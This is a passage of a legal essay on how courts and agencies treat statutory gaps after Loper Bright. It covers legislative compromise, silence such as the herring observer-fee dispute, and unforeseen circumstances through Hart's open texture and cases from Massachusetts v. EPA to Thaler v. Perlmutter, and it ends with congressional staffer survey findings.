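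Textualists often argue that judges should enforce a legislative compromise exactly as legislators struck it and should not settle what they left open. Manning explains in *Inside Congress's Mind* (2015) that textualists think close attention to the words lets legislators fix how far a law should go as well as what it is for. Members have less reason to compromise if they fear that a judge or an agency will later extend the law in the name of its purpose.

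In 1986 the Supreme Court refused to let the Federal Reserve Board widen the statutory definition of a bank. The Court said that appealing to a law's plain purpose against its terms "takes no account of the processes of compromise". Justice Stevens made a similar point in *Landgraf*, where the plaintiff's lawyers argued that applying the Civil Rights Act of 1991 to older cases would serve its purpose more fully. He replied that a legislator might reasonably support new remedies for the future and oppose them for the past.

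The argument works well against anyone who fills a gap by asking what would best serve a statute's main goal, because this may give one side what it failed to win in the negotiations. It applies especially to agencies, which tend to care a good deal about the goals of the programs they run.

Enforcing only what the legislators agreed on is less helpful when they agreed on a word but not on its meaning. Suppose a judge in the bicycle case does this and applies the rule to cars alone. The members who wanted to allow bicycles get 10 points and the others get −2, the same result as the explicit exemption that the council could not pass. The members against bicycles would never have voted for "vehicle" if they had known that judges would do this. Enforcing only the agreed part therefore changes the deal in favor of one side.

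If the clause was a bet on how it would later be interpreted, it may be fairest to give the question to whoever the members expected to decide it when they voted. For many federal statutes passed between 1984 and 2024, that would be an agency, since most of the staffers Gluck and Bressman surveyed knew about *Chevron*, and many said such rules affected their drafting. This is a reasonable argument for treating compromises from those years differently from older or newer ones. But the staffers also indicated that *Chevron* was not a reason for leaving wording ambiguous, so an expectation that the agency would decide may have played little part in the bargain.

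Manning has a more basic doubt. He argues that Congress is too large and complicated to have a shared intention on the hard questions that reach the courts, and that nobody can identify the "legislative deal" as a plain fact without first deciding what should count as one. For example, the surveys suggest that members learn about a bill more from committee reports than from its text, but they vote on the text, and no survey can determine which of the two a court should treat as the bargain. He also doubts that a court could reconstruct a real intention to delegate in any particular case, because staffers named so many factors that affect whether they want courts to defer and didn't say how much each one counts.

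This undermines any attempt to infer from a compromise that Congress chose either the agency or the courts, so it favors neither *Chevron* nor *Loper Bright*. Manning had earlier preferred the "clean lines" of a general rule of deference over case-by-case inquiry.

His doubt goes too far if it means that a divided legislature can never intend to delegate. People who disagree about a result often agree on who should decide it, as they do when they hire an arbitrator. The members of the council could have written "vehicle, as the parks department defines it" without settling their quarrel over bicycles. A court could then rely on the words they had all voted for instead of guessing at a shared intention. When they write only "vehicle", they may also have failed to agree on who should decide, because in the example the members who favored bicycles would have voted against giving the decision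 to a hostile commissioner.

Robinson would discourage unclear compromises by having courts give members of Congress a limited and conditional right to interpret what they had left unclear. Legislators would then bear more of the burden of their ambiguity. One difficulty is that the members who interpret a clause may not be the ones who struck the compromise. The Court in *Landgraf* also insisted that even a majority's wishes become law only if Congress enacts them in the way the Constitution requires.

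## Silence on a question

The gap in *Landgraf* was a missing provision, but a veto and an earlier bill helped the judges see why it was missing. Most silences come with no such record. They also give a judge no words to interpret, so she cannot use the text to rule out any answers, as she could with an unclear word like "bank".

The parks department towed the car at its owner's expense, though the council's rule doesn't mention towing charges. If another ordinance lets the department charge for towing cars from the market square, the judge could reason that the council knew how to authorize a charge and withheld the power here. She could reason instead that the council told the department to keep vehicles out and left it to decide how, including who pays. She could apply a background rule that the council saw no need to write down, perhaps that people who cause a public expense have to cover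 it. Or she could conclude that nobody on the council thought about towing, so the silence is no evidence for either side.

### Who pays for the observer

The statutory silence in the herring dispute behind *Loper Bright* can be read in all four ways. Under the Magnuson-Stevens Act, a 1976 law to stop overfishing, regional councils draft a management plan for each fishery. The National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department, approves the plans and issues them as regulations. A plan may require that observers "be carried on board" fishing boats to collect data, but Congress did not specify who pays for observers on Atlantic herring boats.

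Congress did address payment for observers in three other settings. Foreign boats in American waters must cover the cost of their observers, as must boats in certain programs that assign each participant a quota and boats in the North Pacific, where many of the country's largest fishing companies operate. Congress capped the fees for the North Pacific and the quota programs at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch.

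The fisheries service once paid for all the observers that the herring plan required. In 2020 it issued a rule aiming to put observers on half of all herring trips. If it selected a trip and did not send an observer at its own expense, the boat's owner had to hire one. The service estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

The Supreme Court agreed to hear only the question about *Chevron*, so it never decided whether the owners had to pay. The fullest arguments on that point are in the appeals court ruling that the Court set aside, *Loper Bright Enterprises, Inc. v. Raimondo* (2022), which the service won two to one.

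Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, thought Congress had withheld the power. Other things being equal, he wrote, "silence indicates a lack of authority." Congress had shown three times that it knew how to make boat owners pay. For foreign boats, it had even planned for a shortage of government money, requiring the owners to pay the observers directly in that case.

The caps on fees strengthen Walker's argument. An observer costs $2,130 for a three-day trip, which would fall within a 2 percent cap only if the catch were worth at least $106,500. It would be strange for Congress to protect the big North Pacific companies from high fees while exposing small family businesses on the Atlantic coast to much higher ones without saying so. But Walker overstated the contrast when he wrote that fishermen would spend a fifth of their revenue on monitors. The service had estimated up to a fifth of the owner's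 returns, which are presumably smaller than the value of the catch, on which the caps are based.

Judge Judith Rogers, writing for the majority, thought that the observer clause, "through its silence, leaves room for agency discretion" over how to design a monitoring program. She also relied on a catch-all clause that lets plans include other measures "necessary and appropriate" for managing a fishery, and on an instruction to minimize costs to the industry, which implies that the service may impose some. She did not think the payment provisions for other fisheries showed that Congress had ruled out payment here. In the North Pacific, for example, the money goes through a government fund, whereas herring boat owners would pay observers directly. Rogers conceded that the text did not compel the service's reading but upheld it as reasonable under *Chevron*.

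If the service can make fishermen pay for whatever helps it manage a fishery, Walker asked, could it also make them drive officials to the office when gas gets expensive? In his more serious example, Congress cuts off money for enforcement and the service orders the industry to pay for private contractors instead. Congress would then lose some of the control it has over agencies through their budgets.

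In 2023, in a companion case about a boat called the *Relentless*, the federal appeals court in Boston relied on the background rule that regulated businesses ordinarily bear the cost of complying with regulations. Congress does not need to repeat this rule in every statute. If a plan requires a certain kind of net, everyone understands that the owner buys the net.

Walker had already argued that observers are different, because Congress let plans "require the use" of particular gear but require only that observers "be carried". The cost of carrying someone is some extra fuel and a bunk that a working fisherman might have used, and does not naturally include that person's wages. The service could not name another agency that made an industry pay for its own inspections without express direction from Congress, so Walker concluded that such a power was not the sort of thing that "goes without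 saying".

Under a competing background rule, an agency may spend only the money that Congress gives it. A judge who looks to ordinary practice must therefore decide whether the relevant practice is the rule about compliance costs, which favors the service, or the rule about budgets, which favors the fishermen.

In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice Roberts read silence in two of these ways when interpreting a single section of the Administrative Procedure Act. He argued that Congress would have required deference on questions of law if it had wanted it, which treats an omission as deliberate. Justice Kagan pointed out that Congress had not expressly told courts to decide legal questions afresh either. Roberts replied that some things "go without saying", which treats an omission as unimportant because everyone already knew the rule. Both inferences may be right, but a judge needs some reason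 beyond the silence to choose between them.

Congress may also never have thought about paying for observers on herring boats. It had plainly considered the cost of observers in general, but members may not have asked what would happen in a fishery where the government was not yet short of money. In that case the silence is not evidence either way, and a court has to ask whether some other provision gives the service this power.

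### The mediation board and the power plants

The National Mediation Board handles labor disputes on American railroads and airlines. When workers disagree about which union represents them, the Railway Labor Act lets the board investigate "upon request of either party to the dispute". The employer is not a party, and for more than fifty years the board investigated only when employees or their representatives asked.

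In 1989 the board announced that railroads could also start an investigation after a merger, and that the board could start one itself. It did this because a merger can leave workers in the same job represented by different unions. Nineteen rail unions and union groups sued. The board answered that Congress had not prohibited investigations in other circumstances, so it was free to conduct them.

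In *Railway Labor Executives' Association v. National Mediation Board* (1994), the full federal appeals court in Washington rejected the procedures by five votes to four, even though *Chevron* was then in force. Judge Harry Edwards wrote that the board came close to claiming power "merely by virtue of its existence". It could cite no provision that let it act without a request. Edwards also gave weight to the board's practice over half a century.

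The Supreme Court treated silence differently in *Entergy Corp. v. Riverkeeper, Inc.* (2009). Large power plants draw in river and sea water for cooling, which crushes fish against screens and sucks small organisms into the machinery. The Clean Water Act requires their intake structures to reflect the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact". Congress did not specify whether the EPA could weigh a technology's costs against its benefits.

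The EPA told more than 500 existing power plants to reduce the number of fish and shellfish killed against their water-intake screens by 80 to 95 percent. It could have required the plants to recycle their cooling water, which would have cut the deaths by up to 98 percent but cost about $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the rule it chose. It also allowed exceptions where a plant's costs would be significantly greater than the benefits.

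Environmental groups and several states argued that Congress had ruled out comparing costs with benefits, because the same Act expressly calls for that comparison under two other technology standards but not under this one. Justice Stevens accepted this argument in dissent, and Walker later made nearly the same argument about the herring boats.

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that the argument "proves too much". Congress had listed no factors for the EPA to consider when choosing the best technology for intake structures. If silence meant prohibition, the agency could not consider anything, yet it had to set a standard. SCOTUSblog's *Reading the meaning of silence* quotes Scalia's conclusion that Congress had meant only "a refusal to tie the agency's hands".

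The cases differ mainly in what each agency needed the silence for. The EPA already had the power and the duty to set standards for intake structures, and the statute was silent on how to do so. The mediation board had power to investigate on request, and it claimed that the silence allowed it to investigate without one. A court can check for this difference by asking which provision the agency could cite without relying on the silence. The EPA could cite the section on intake structures, but the mediation board had no provision to cite for investigating without a request.

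When a statute gives an agency authority but is silent on a question within that authority, the silence can reasonably leave the choice to the agency. Silence cannot itself be the source of the authority, because an agency would then have every power that Congress had not denied it, and no legislature can list everything it does not want an agency to do. Rogers drew a similar line in the herring case, writing that not every silence is an implicit delegation but that this one was, because it occurred in a comprehensive program that Congress had told the service to run.

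A grant of authority does not always let an agency decide a question on which the statute is silent. In 2001 the Supreme Court, also in an opinion by Scalia, held that the EPA could not consider costs when it set national air quality standards. The agency clearly had authority to set those standards, but Congress had told it to set them at the level needed to protect public health, and had expressly mentioned costs in other parts of the Clean Air Act. *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2009) notes that *Entergy* did not overturn that ruling. A grant that names one goal may leave no room for others. "Best technology" is looser, because the best technology could be the most effective one or the one that gives the most protection for the money.

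*Entergy* might also be decided differently today. Scalia asked only whether the EPA's reading was reasonable, whereas a court would now have to find the best reading. His point that the agency must be able to consider something does not depend on deference, but it does not prove that the agency may compare costs with benefits. A court would therefore take Stevens's argument more seriously, though the ruling still stands as precedent.

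The herring rule falls between *Entergy* and the mediation board's case. Unlike the board, the service can cite provisions for what it did. But neither the observer clause nor the catch-all clause mentions wages, so the case depends on how broadly those clauses apply. In the same year as the herring rule, the federal appeals court in New Orleans reminded the same service, in a passage that Walker quotes, that Congress does not delegate authority "merely by not withholding it". The two sides in the herring case do not dispute that principle, but they disagree about whether Congress withheld this power or had already granted it.

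### The herring rule after *Loper Bright*

In July 2025 William Smith, a federal trial judge in Rhode Island, became the first judge to rule on the herring rule after *Loper Bright*. He had upheld the rule in 2021 by deferring to the service. In *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025), he had to find the best reading of the Act himself, and he upheld the rule again.

Smith began with the background rule that businesses pay the cost of complying with regulations. In his view, the catch-all clause also delegated broad discretion to the service "in no uncertain terms". The fishermen argued that Congress had withheld the power to make them pay for observers, because it had provided for payment on foreign boats but not on theirs. Smith answered that they had ignored the catch-all clause. He also cited a clause that lets the service punish owners who have not made "any payment required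 for observer services", and agreed with the Boston judges that the penalty would make no sense unless Congress expected boat owners to pay observers.

The penalty clause is weaker evidence than that. An express provision sometimes requires owners of foreign boats to pay observers directly, so the penalty would have a use even if owners of herring boats never had to pay. But Congress did not limit the clause to foreign boats, so it still gives the service some support.

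The ruling fits the distinction between the two kinds of silence. Smith first found a broad grant of power in the catch-all clause, and after that the lack of a provision on payment mattered little to him. In *Relentless v. Dept. of Commerce Notice of Appeal* (2025), the fishermen's lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance complained that he had ignored the principle that silence does not confer power on administrators. That complaint misses his reasoning, because he did not infer the power from silence.

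The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* makes a better objection, that Smith assumed without explanation that making boats pay for observers was the kind of measure the catch-all clause covers. Smith looked for the limits of the service's discretion in the Act's general standards for fishery plans, in a statute on the treatment of small businesses, and in the Constitution. He did not compare the payment rule with the other measures Congress listed for fishery plans, such as catch limits, gear rules and protected coral zones. Walker had made that comparison in 2022 and found nothing like the payment rule on the list. Smith also did not discuss the caps on fees in other fisheries, which are probably the best evidence that Congress wanted to control these payments closely.

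The distinction therefore depends on how the court reads the grant. If "necessary and appropriate" covers anything that helps to manage a fishery, the service will always have a provision to cite, and the Act's silence will never count against it. If the clause covers only measures like those around it, the service had to rely on silence for its power over wages, as the mediation board did for its power over investigations. The fishermen probably have the better textual case, mainly because of the caps, but it is close.

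The fishermen appealed Smith's ruling to the court in Boston, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which filed a brief on their side in January 2026, listed the appeal as pending. The appeals court in Washington held a new hearing in the original *Loper Bright* case in late 2024, according to a Reuters report on the industry news site Saving Seafood. That case was also still open in May 2026, when the fishermen's lead lawyer, Ryan Mulvey, described the arguments in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026). The government was arguing that its power to require observers includes the power to decide how to fund them or, if not, that the catch-all clause covers the payments.

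By then the government no longer seemed to want the rule. On May 1, 2026, the head of the fisheries service wrote to the New England council, asking it to revise and perhaps withdraw the payment requirement. According to Saving Seafood, he called the herring monitoring requirements "unused provisions" that were not achieving their goals. Mulvey noted that the letter cited a presidential order on the seafood industry and did not mention the end of *Chevron*. If the council or the Commerce Department withdraws the requirement, the courts may never settle who had to pay for the observers.

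## Circumstances the drafters never foresaw

Members of Congress who voted for observers on fishing boats could have asked who would pay them on herring boats, but nobody drafting a park rule in 1958 could have asked about delivery robots. Hart discusses such unforeseeable questions in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He wrote that lawmakers work under two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim", and that the first produces the second. Because they cannot know every combination of circumstances that the future will bring, they have not decided what they want in all of them.

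In Hart's version of the park example, the council that bans vehicles has cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and has decided that peace and quiet justifies excluding them. Then a child brings an electric toy car. The council never weighed a little noise against a child's pleasure, so it has no policy on toy cars to discover. Whoever applies the rule must choose between the two interests. That choice makes the council's aim more definite and incidentally settles part of what "vehicle" means in this rule.

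Better drafting would not have helped much. The council could have defined a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, which would have settled the case of the toy car but also that of the motorized wheelchair. Hart objected that the council would then be deciding such cases "in the dark", before it knew anything about them. He thought lawmakers should not even want a rule so detailed that nobody ever had to make a fresh choice.

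### Cats, gold and mothers

Hart called this feature of rules their "open texture". The phrase comes from Friedrich Waismann, a Vienna Circle philosopher who moved to Oxford in 1939. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev 2022) reports that Waismann's German term was the "porosity" of concepts, and that the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English phrase.

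In a 1945 paper, Waismann asked how anyone could verify that there is a cat next door, since a creature that looks, feels and purrs like a cat might later grow to a gigantic size or come back to life after dying. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that nothing people have said or done with the word "cat" so far determines whether it applies to this animal. Waismann thought the same of gold, since somebody might find a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off an unknown kind of radiation. He called this open texture and distinguished it from ordinary vagueness. People can remove vagueness by drawing a line, such as by calling a man "tall" if he is at least 1.835 meters, but they can't remove open texture because they can't foresee every doubt that might arise.

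Philosophers still argue about this account. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces the idea to Wittgenstein and criticizes Waismann for treating open texture as the possibility of vagueness. For lawyers, the bigger issue is how widely the idea applies. Waismann's claim holds for almost any word about the physical world if events are strange enough, but councils don't need to plan for such events. Thornton, in *Closing In on Open Texture*, warns against extending Hart's version that far.

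Councils need to worry about features that have always occurred together but may later occur separately. Shapiro and Roberts take an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Now one woman can produce the egg, another can carry the fetus and a third can bring up the baby, and Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother.

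### New things that old words cover

Many new circumstances do not make a statute indeterminate. In the Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), states and environmental groups challenged the EPA's refusal to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set standards for "any air pollutant" from new cars that, in the administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The EPA argued that Congress had not meant the agency to deal with climate change, and that carbon dioxide was therefore not an air pollutant.

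Justice Stevens, writing for five justices, acknowledged that the members of Congress who drafted the provision might not have realized that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. But he quoted an earlier case to say that applying a law to a situation Congress did not expect "does not demonstrate ambiguity. It demonstrates breadth." The Act defines an air pollutant to include any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air, and carbon dioxide is plainly one.

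In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA lost its argument that greenhouse gases fell outside the Clean Air Act, even though *Chevron* was in full force. Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have deferred to the agency's view that gases spread through the whole atmosphere differ from pollution near the ground. Justice Stevens answered that Congress would hardly have written such a broad definition and then let the agency narrow it whenever that was convenient. The EPA still had to judge whether greenhouse gases were dangerous. When an old term plainly covers something Congress did not foresee, Congress has still settled the question, and the agency has no gap to fill.

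*Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018) treats a statute's meaning as fixed when Congress passes it, but allows that meaning to cover new things. A 1937 statute taxes railroad workers' pay, which it defines as "any form of money remuneration". Railroads at the time also paid workers in food, lodging and train tickets, which Congress left untaxed. Some railroads now grant stock options, and the government wanted to tax them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for five justices, found that "money" in 1937 ordinarily meant a medium of exchange. Few people use stock to buy things, so the options were not taxable. Wages paid by electronic transfer would count as money, however uncommon such transfers were in 1937, because what serves as a medium of exchange can change.

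Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, observed that a worker can't buy groceries directly with a paycheck any more than with stock, because she has to deposit the paycheck first. About half the employees at the railroads in the case had used a method in which agents bought the stock, sold it immediately and put the proceeds in the employee's bank account, much like wages. Both sides accepted that a 1937 law could cover new forms of pay, but they disagreed about whether the important feature of money was that shops accept it or that it ends up as cash in a worker's account.

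Gorsuch had good evidence for his choice. The same Congress had taxed "all remuneration" in other industries, including pay in any medium other than cash, so it knew how to write a broader law. Without such evidence, the 1937 meaning of "money" might not have settled much, because few people then had any reason to separate the two features.

### New things that pull a word apart

Suppose the park rule fines "the driver" of any van that injures somebody. In 1958 the driver sat at the wheel, steered the van and could stop it. A robot van might have a sleeping passenger, an operator watching from another city and a company that wrote the software, each of which has something in common with the 1958 driver. A judge can consult a dictionary from that year, but whoever wrote the entry had no need to say which of the driver's features was essential, because one person had them all.

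Context often settles a word's meaning even when technology has separated the features the word usually combines. A law that gives a "mother" time off to recover from childbirth clearly means the woman who gave birth, whoever supplied the egg. So before treating the question as open, a judge has to check whether the particular law depends on one of those features.

Unforeseen circumstances can also make a statute's numerical thresholds unsuitable. Several permit programs under the Clean Air Act apply to sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of pollution a year. Such thresholds separated large plants from small buildings fairly well for ordinary pollutants, but they do not for carbon dioxide, because heating an office block can exceed them. After the 2007 ruling, the EPA read "air pollutant" in the permit programs to include greenhouse gases, which would have extended the programs to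 millions of small sources such as hotels. In *UARG v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected that reading and held that a source did not need a permit merely because of its greenhouse gases, although the Act's general definition still covered them. Applying a broad definition to a new circumstance can therefore give the right result in one section of a law and the wrong result in another.

According to Shapiro and Roberts, when the features a word once covered together no longer coincide, a community of speakers can decide the new case one way or the other, let the word acquire two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A judge is largely limited to the first option, because the plaintiff either is or is not the mother. A body with power to write rules can create a new category with its own rules, such as a "remote operator" with some of a driver's duties.

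### Delegating a question and delegating a field

This flexibility is part of the case for leaving unforeseen circumstances to agencies. Somebody has to adapt the law, Congress rarely has time, and the agency usually sees the change first because companies come to it for permits. Justice Kagan listed unanticipated problems among the gaps she would leave to agencies in *Loper Bright*, and she had argued the point more fully in her dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). She wrote that "Congress knows what it doesn't and can't know when it drafts a statute," and so gives an expert agency power to deal with problems as they arise. Lazarus (2024) credits fifty years of success in environmental law to Congress writing broad language and the EPA using it. That record is a good reason to want such delegations, but it cannot show that a particular statute contains one.

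On the other side, Roberts objects in *Loper Bright* that a Congress which never considered a question has not necessarily chosen an agency to answer it. This objection is strongest when the circumstances were unforeseen, because nobody can delegate a decision without knowing that there is one to make.

In *West Virginia* the majority was also suspicious of agencies that find new powers in old laws. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to limit pollution from power plants by identifying the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the agency had based its limits on equipment and methods that made each plant run more cleanly. In 2015, to fight climate change, it set limits that assumed the country would shift from coal to cleaner sources, cutting coal's share of electricity from 38 percent to 27 percent by 2030.

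Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the EPA needed "clear congressional authorization" for a step of that size, a requirement known as the major questions doctrine, and did not have it. He relied in part on the agency's having gone 45 years without using the power. Adler's *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers About Major Questions* (2022) describes the Court as wary of letting agencies "pour new wine out of old bottles", but faults Roberts for giving too little attention to the statute's text.

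Long disuse of a power is weak evidence that an agency lacks it when the circumstances are new. An agency has no reason to use a power before the problem that calls for it arises, and the EPA had explained that improving individual plants would cut too little carbon dioxide. Roberts partly answered this by pointing to 2005, when the EPA let plants trade allowances for mercury emissions but still based the cap on what scrubbers could remove. The agency could have claimed something like the broader power then, but it did not.

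*Loper Bright* puts agencies at a further disadvantage here. The Supreme Court noted that judges had long given special respect to executive officials' readings of a law if they were adopted around the time the law passed and kept since. An agency facing a new technology can't offer a reading that old, however well it understands the technology.

The objection that Congress cannot delegate a question it never conceived of fails if Congress delegated a whole field rather than a particular question. A homeowner who leaves a caretaker in charge for a year has never thought about the particular pipe that bursts while he is away. The caretaker may still call a plumber, because the owner gave her the job of looking after the house and expected surprises. She may not sell the house, even if prices rise unexpectedly, because selling it is not part of that job.

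According to Hart, legislatures sometimes recognize from the start that the cases in a field, such as fair rates or safe systems of work, will vary too much for uniform rules. They then set a very general standard and leave an administrative body to work out what it requires in each industry. Hart thought that such a body exercises discretion, since apart from extreme cases there is no "uniquely correct answer" for it to find. When the unpredictable cases involve matters of common experience, legislatures may instead tell people to take reasonable care and let courts, rather than an agency, correct them afterwards.

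To settle an unforeseen question, an agency must point to a provision that gives it continuing charge of a field, and show that the question falls inside that field and that the law does not already answer it. The Clean Air Act's provision on cars is close to a model of such a grant because it covers "any" pollutant and calls for the administrator's judgment about danger. Justice Stevens thought Congress had written the provision broadly to keep the Act from becoming obsolete.

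It is hard to tell where a field ends. Everyone in *West Virginia v. EPA* agreed that Congress had put the EPA in charge of limiting pollution from existing power plants. Roberts took the field to be making plants cleaner, and Kagan took it to be reducing their emissions by whatever system worked best. Kagan had the stronger textual argument. "System" is a broad term, which she distinguished from a vague one, and in 1977 Congress had required a "technological" system for new plants but not for existing ones.

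Roberts's side is stronger on what people usually mean when they put someone in charge. Wurman (2024) argues in *Importance and Interpretive Questions* that lawmakers and private parties tend to speak clearly when they authorize others to make important decisions, and that readers expect them to. For example, an owner who wanted her caretaker to sell the house would have said so. Wurman would use this expectation only to choose between readings of an unclear law, and adds that some laws grant very large powers whether or not Congress was explicit. Under either approach, a question's importance affects whether it falls within the agency's field much more than its novelty does. The EPA could regulate greenhouse gases from cars in 2007, even though the problem was new, because setting limits on exhaust was its ordinary work.

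### Internet service

Three rulings from early 2025 applied old statutes to new technology. In each, the judges decided the question themselves and concluded that the old wording supplied an answer.

The earliest case was about the rules for companies that sell internet access. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes a "telecommunications service", which carries information of the customer's choosing without changing it, from an "information service", which offers a way to acquire, store or process information. A company that sells a telecommunications service is a common carrier, like a railroad, and must charge reasonable rates and treat customers alike. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted to stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, a policy called net neutrality, but it could impose this only on common carriers.

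For nearly twenty years the FCC classed internet access as an information service. It then reversed itself in 2015, 2018 and 2024, as the presidency changed hands. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 decisions under *Chevron*. The Sixth Circuit appeals court looked for the best reading of the Act when it reviewed the 2024 order in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). Judge Richard Griffin held that internet providers do more than carry data, because they give customers the ability to retrieve and use it. He set the order aside, writing that *Loper Bright* allowed the court to "end the FCC's vacillations". The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) reports that the court also ruled that the FCC must leave mobile internet service lightly regulated.

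The novelty of the technology mattered less than one might expect. The internet was already known in 1996, and the court could quote the FCC's own 1998 report, which treated internet access as an information service. But the market had changed. Most online households in 1996 rented a telephone line from one company and used it to dial an internet provider, whereas a broadband company sells the line and the access together. The drafters had two categories for two businesses that have since merged, which is the reverse of what happened to "mother". The commission has broad authority, but that does not obviously include choosing which category a company belongs to, since Congress used the categories to set the limits of the commission's power.

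The ruling has stood, and the advocacy groups that had defended the 2024 order announced in August 2025 that they would not take the case to the Supreme Court. In July 2026 the full Sixth Circuit agreed to rehear *Ohio Telecom Ass'n v. FCC*, a separate case about the commission's rules on data breaches.

### Gun kits

*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned kits of parts that buyers assemble into guns at home. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to have a license, mark each gun with a serial number and check buyers' backgrounds. When Congress passed the Act, making a reliable gun at home was too expensive for most people. Plastics and cheaper tools changed that, and police began finding thousands of guns with no serial number. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives issued a rule that treated some kits as firearms.

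The Act covers any "weapon" that will fire a bullet, is designed to, or "may readily be converted" to. Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, held that at least some kits meet this definition. He reasoned that people often use the name of a manufactured object for an unfinished one, such as a table they have bought but not yet put together. One kit contained every necessary part, and a person who had never seen it before made a working gun from it in 21 minutes. Thomas dissented because he thought a box of parts is not yet a weapon.

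The bureau won, but the Supreme Court did not defer to it. Home gunsmithing of this kind was new, but the phrase "may readily be converted" already covered objects that were not quite guns. This was therefore a case of breadth, and Gorsuch used the same method he had used for electronic wages. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, he needed to find only that it was valid for some kits. He did not settle how much drilling and filing a kit may require before it stops being a weapon. That is a matter of degree, and the bureau will probably face it before any judge does.

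### A machine as author

Until recently, anything that composed a picture was also a person who could own property, sign contracts and leave heirs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a new technology had separated these features. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system that generated a picture, and he applied to register the copyright, naming the system as the sole author. The Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author.

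The federal appeals court in Washington ruled unanimously for the Copyright Office, basing its decision on the Copyright Act of 1976. Judge Patricia Millett pointed to provisions that make sense only if authors are people. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, passes to the author's family on death, and is transferred by signature. Thaler's best reply was that companies can hold copyright as authors of their employees' work, so the Act does not always require a human author. Millett answered that the Act says an employer is "considered" the author, meaning that the law treats the employer as the author even though it is not one.

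Her argument shows how context can settle a question that a word's ordinary meaning leaves open. Everyday use of "author" before 1976 did not rule out a machine, because the question had rarely come up, but the rest of the Act did. The idea was not entirely unforeseen, either. The Copyright Office had required a human author since at least 1973, and a commission that Congress set up in the 1970s to study new technology had considered whether computers could be authors and concluded that they were tools.

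In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. Because he had named the machine as the only author, the judges did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to a picture made with AI to count as its author. The length of copyright and the rules on inheritance will not help answer that question, but the Copyright Office already has to answer it for each application it receives.

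## Whether courts can tell the kinds apart

The judges in the internet, gun-kit and copyright cases did not have to ask what kind of gap they faced, because they thought the old wording supplied an answer. A judge who finds no answer might look to the kind of gap for evidence of delegation. That will help her only if members of Congress want agencies to settle some kinds of gap and not others, and if she can recognize the kinds without letting the result she prefers sway her.

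### What drafters said

The best evidence of what Congress wants is still Gluck and Bressman's survey. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they asked 137 congressional staffers the same 171 questions and invited comments. Fifty-four worked for Democrats and 52 for Republicans. The other 31 were nonpartisan, nearly all from the House and Senate's professional drafting offices.

Only about 650 people held such jobs, so the response was good for a group that rarely talks to researchers. But the staffers volunteered, and may have been unusually interested in how courts read statutes. Gluck and Bressman compared them with a random selection of other staffers and found no significant difference in party or chamber, though professional drafters were overrepresented. For a judge, a bigger limit is that the staffers described drafters' general habits, not what anyone intended in a particular statute.

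Nearly all the staffers named the need for consensus as a cause of ambiguity, but nearly all named other causes too. Ninety-three percent named the complexity of the issue, 92 percent lack of time and 91 percent a wish to leave the decision to an agency. At least three quarters of the staffers must therefore have named all four of these causes. Seventy-seven percent said that drafters did not know the best solution.

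Because these figures count staffers rather than statutes, they do not show that most unclear provisions leave a point to an agency, only that nearly all the staffers had evidently seen drafters do so. They also do not show whether Chief Justice Roberts was right to suspect that most ambiguities are accidents. They do make it likely that the ambiguity in a single clause often has several causes. A staffer may write "appropriate" because it is midnight, the provision is technical and two senators are still arguing over it, and may also hope that the agency will work something out. A judge would learn nothing useful by asking which of these caused the gap.

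The staffers distinguished more sharply between the questions that a gap leaves open. Matters within an agency's expertise ranked second, after the details of implementation, with 93 percent saying that drafters mean agencies to settle them. Omissions came third, followed by the division of work between federal and state agencies at 70 percent. Far fewer staffers said the same of major economic questions (38 percent), major political questions (33 percent) and major policy questions (28 percent). Several said that elected members want to decide those major questions themselves.

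Omissions are the only category that describes the form of a gap. Most staffers thought that drafters want agencies to deal with omissions, which is some evidence against Judge Walker's remark that silence indicates a lack of authority. However, "omission" covers both a forgotten filing deadline and a statute's silence on whether an agency can make an industry pay for its own inspectors, and the staffers were probably thinking of programs that an agency already ran.

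Gluck and Bressman did not ask about vague and ambiguous wording separately, or ask staffers how they would define ambiguity, so the survey does not directly test Hoopes's claim that Congress delegates by using vague words. But one of their observations gives a reason to doubt it. Courts had applied *Chevron* to the words "charge", "percentile" and "student", and Gluck and Bressman thought it unlikely that drafters could often predict which words would cause a dispute. Somebody who writes "student" into a tax law may never wonder whether the word covers a hospital's trainee doctors, a question the Supreme Court had to decide. A drafter can easily fail to notice that a word is vague, just as she can fail to notice that it has two meanings.

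### Signals outside the gap

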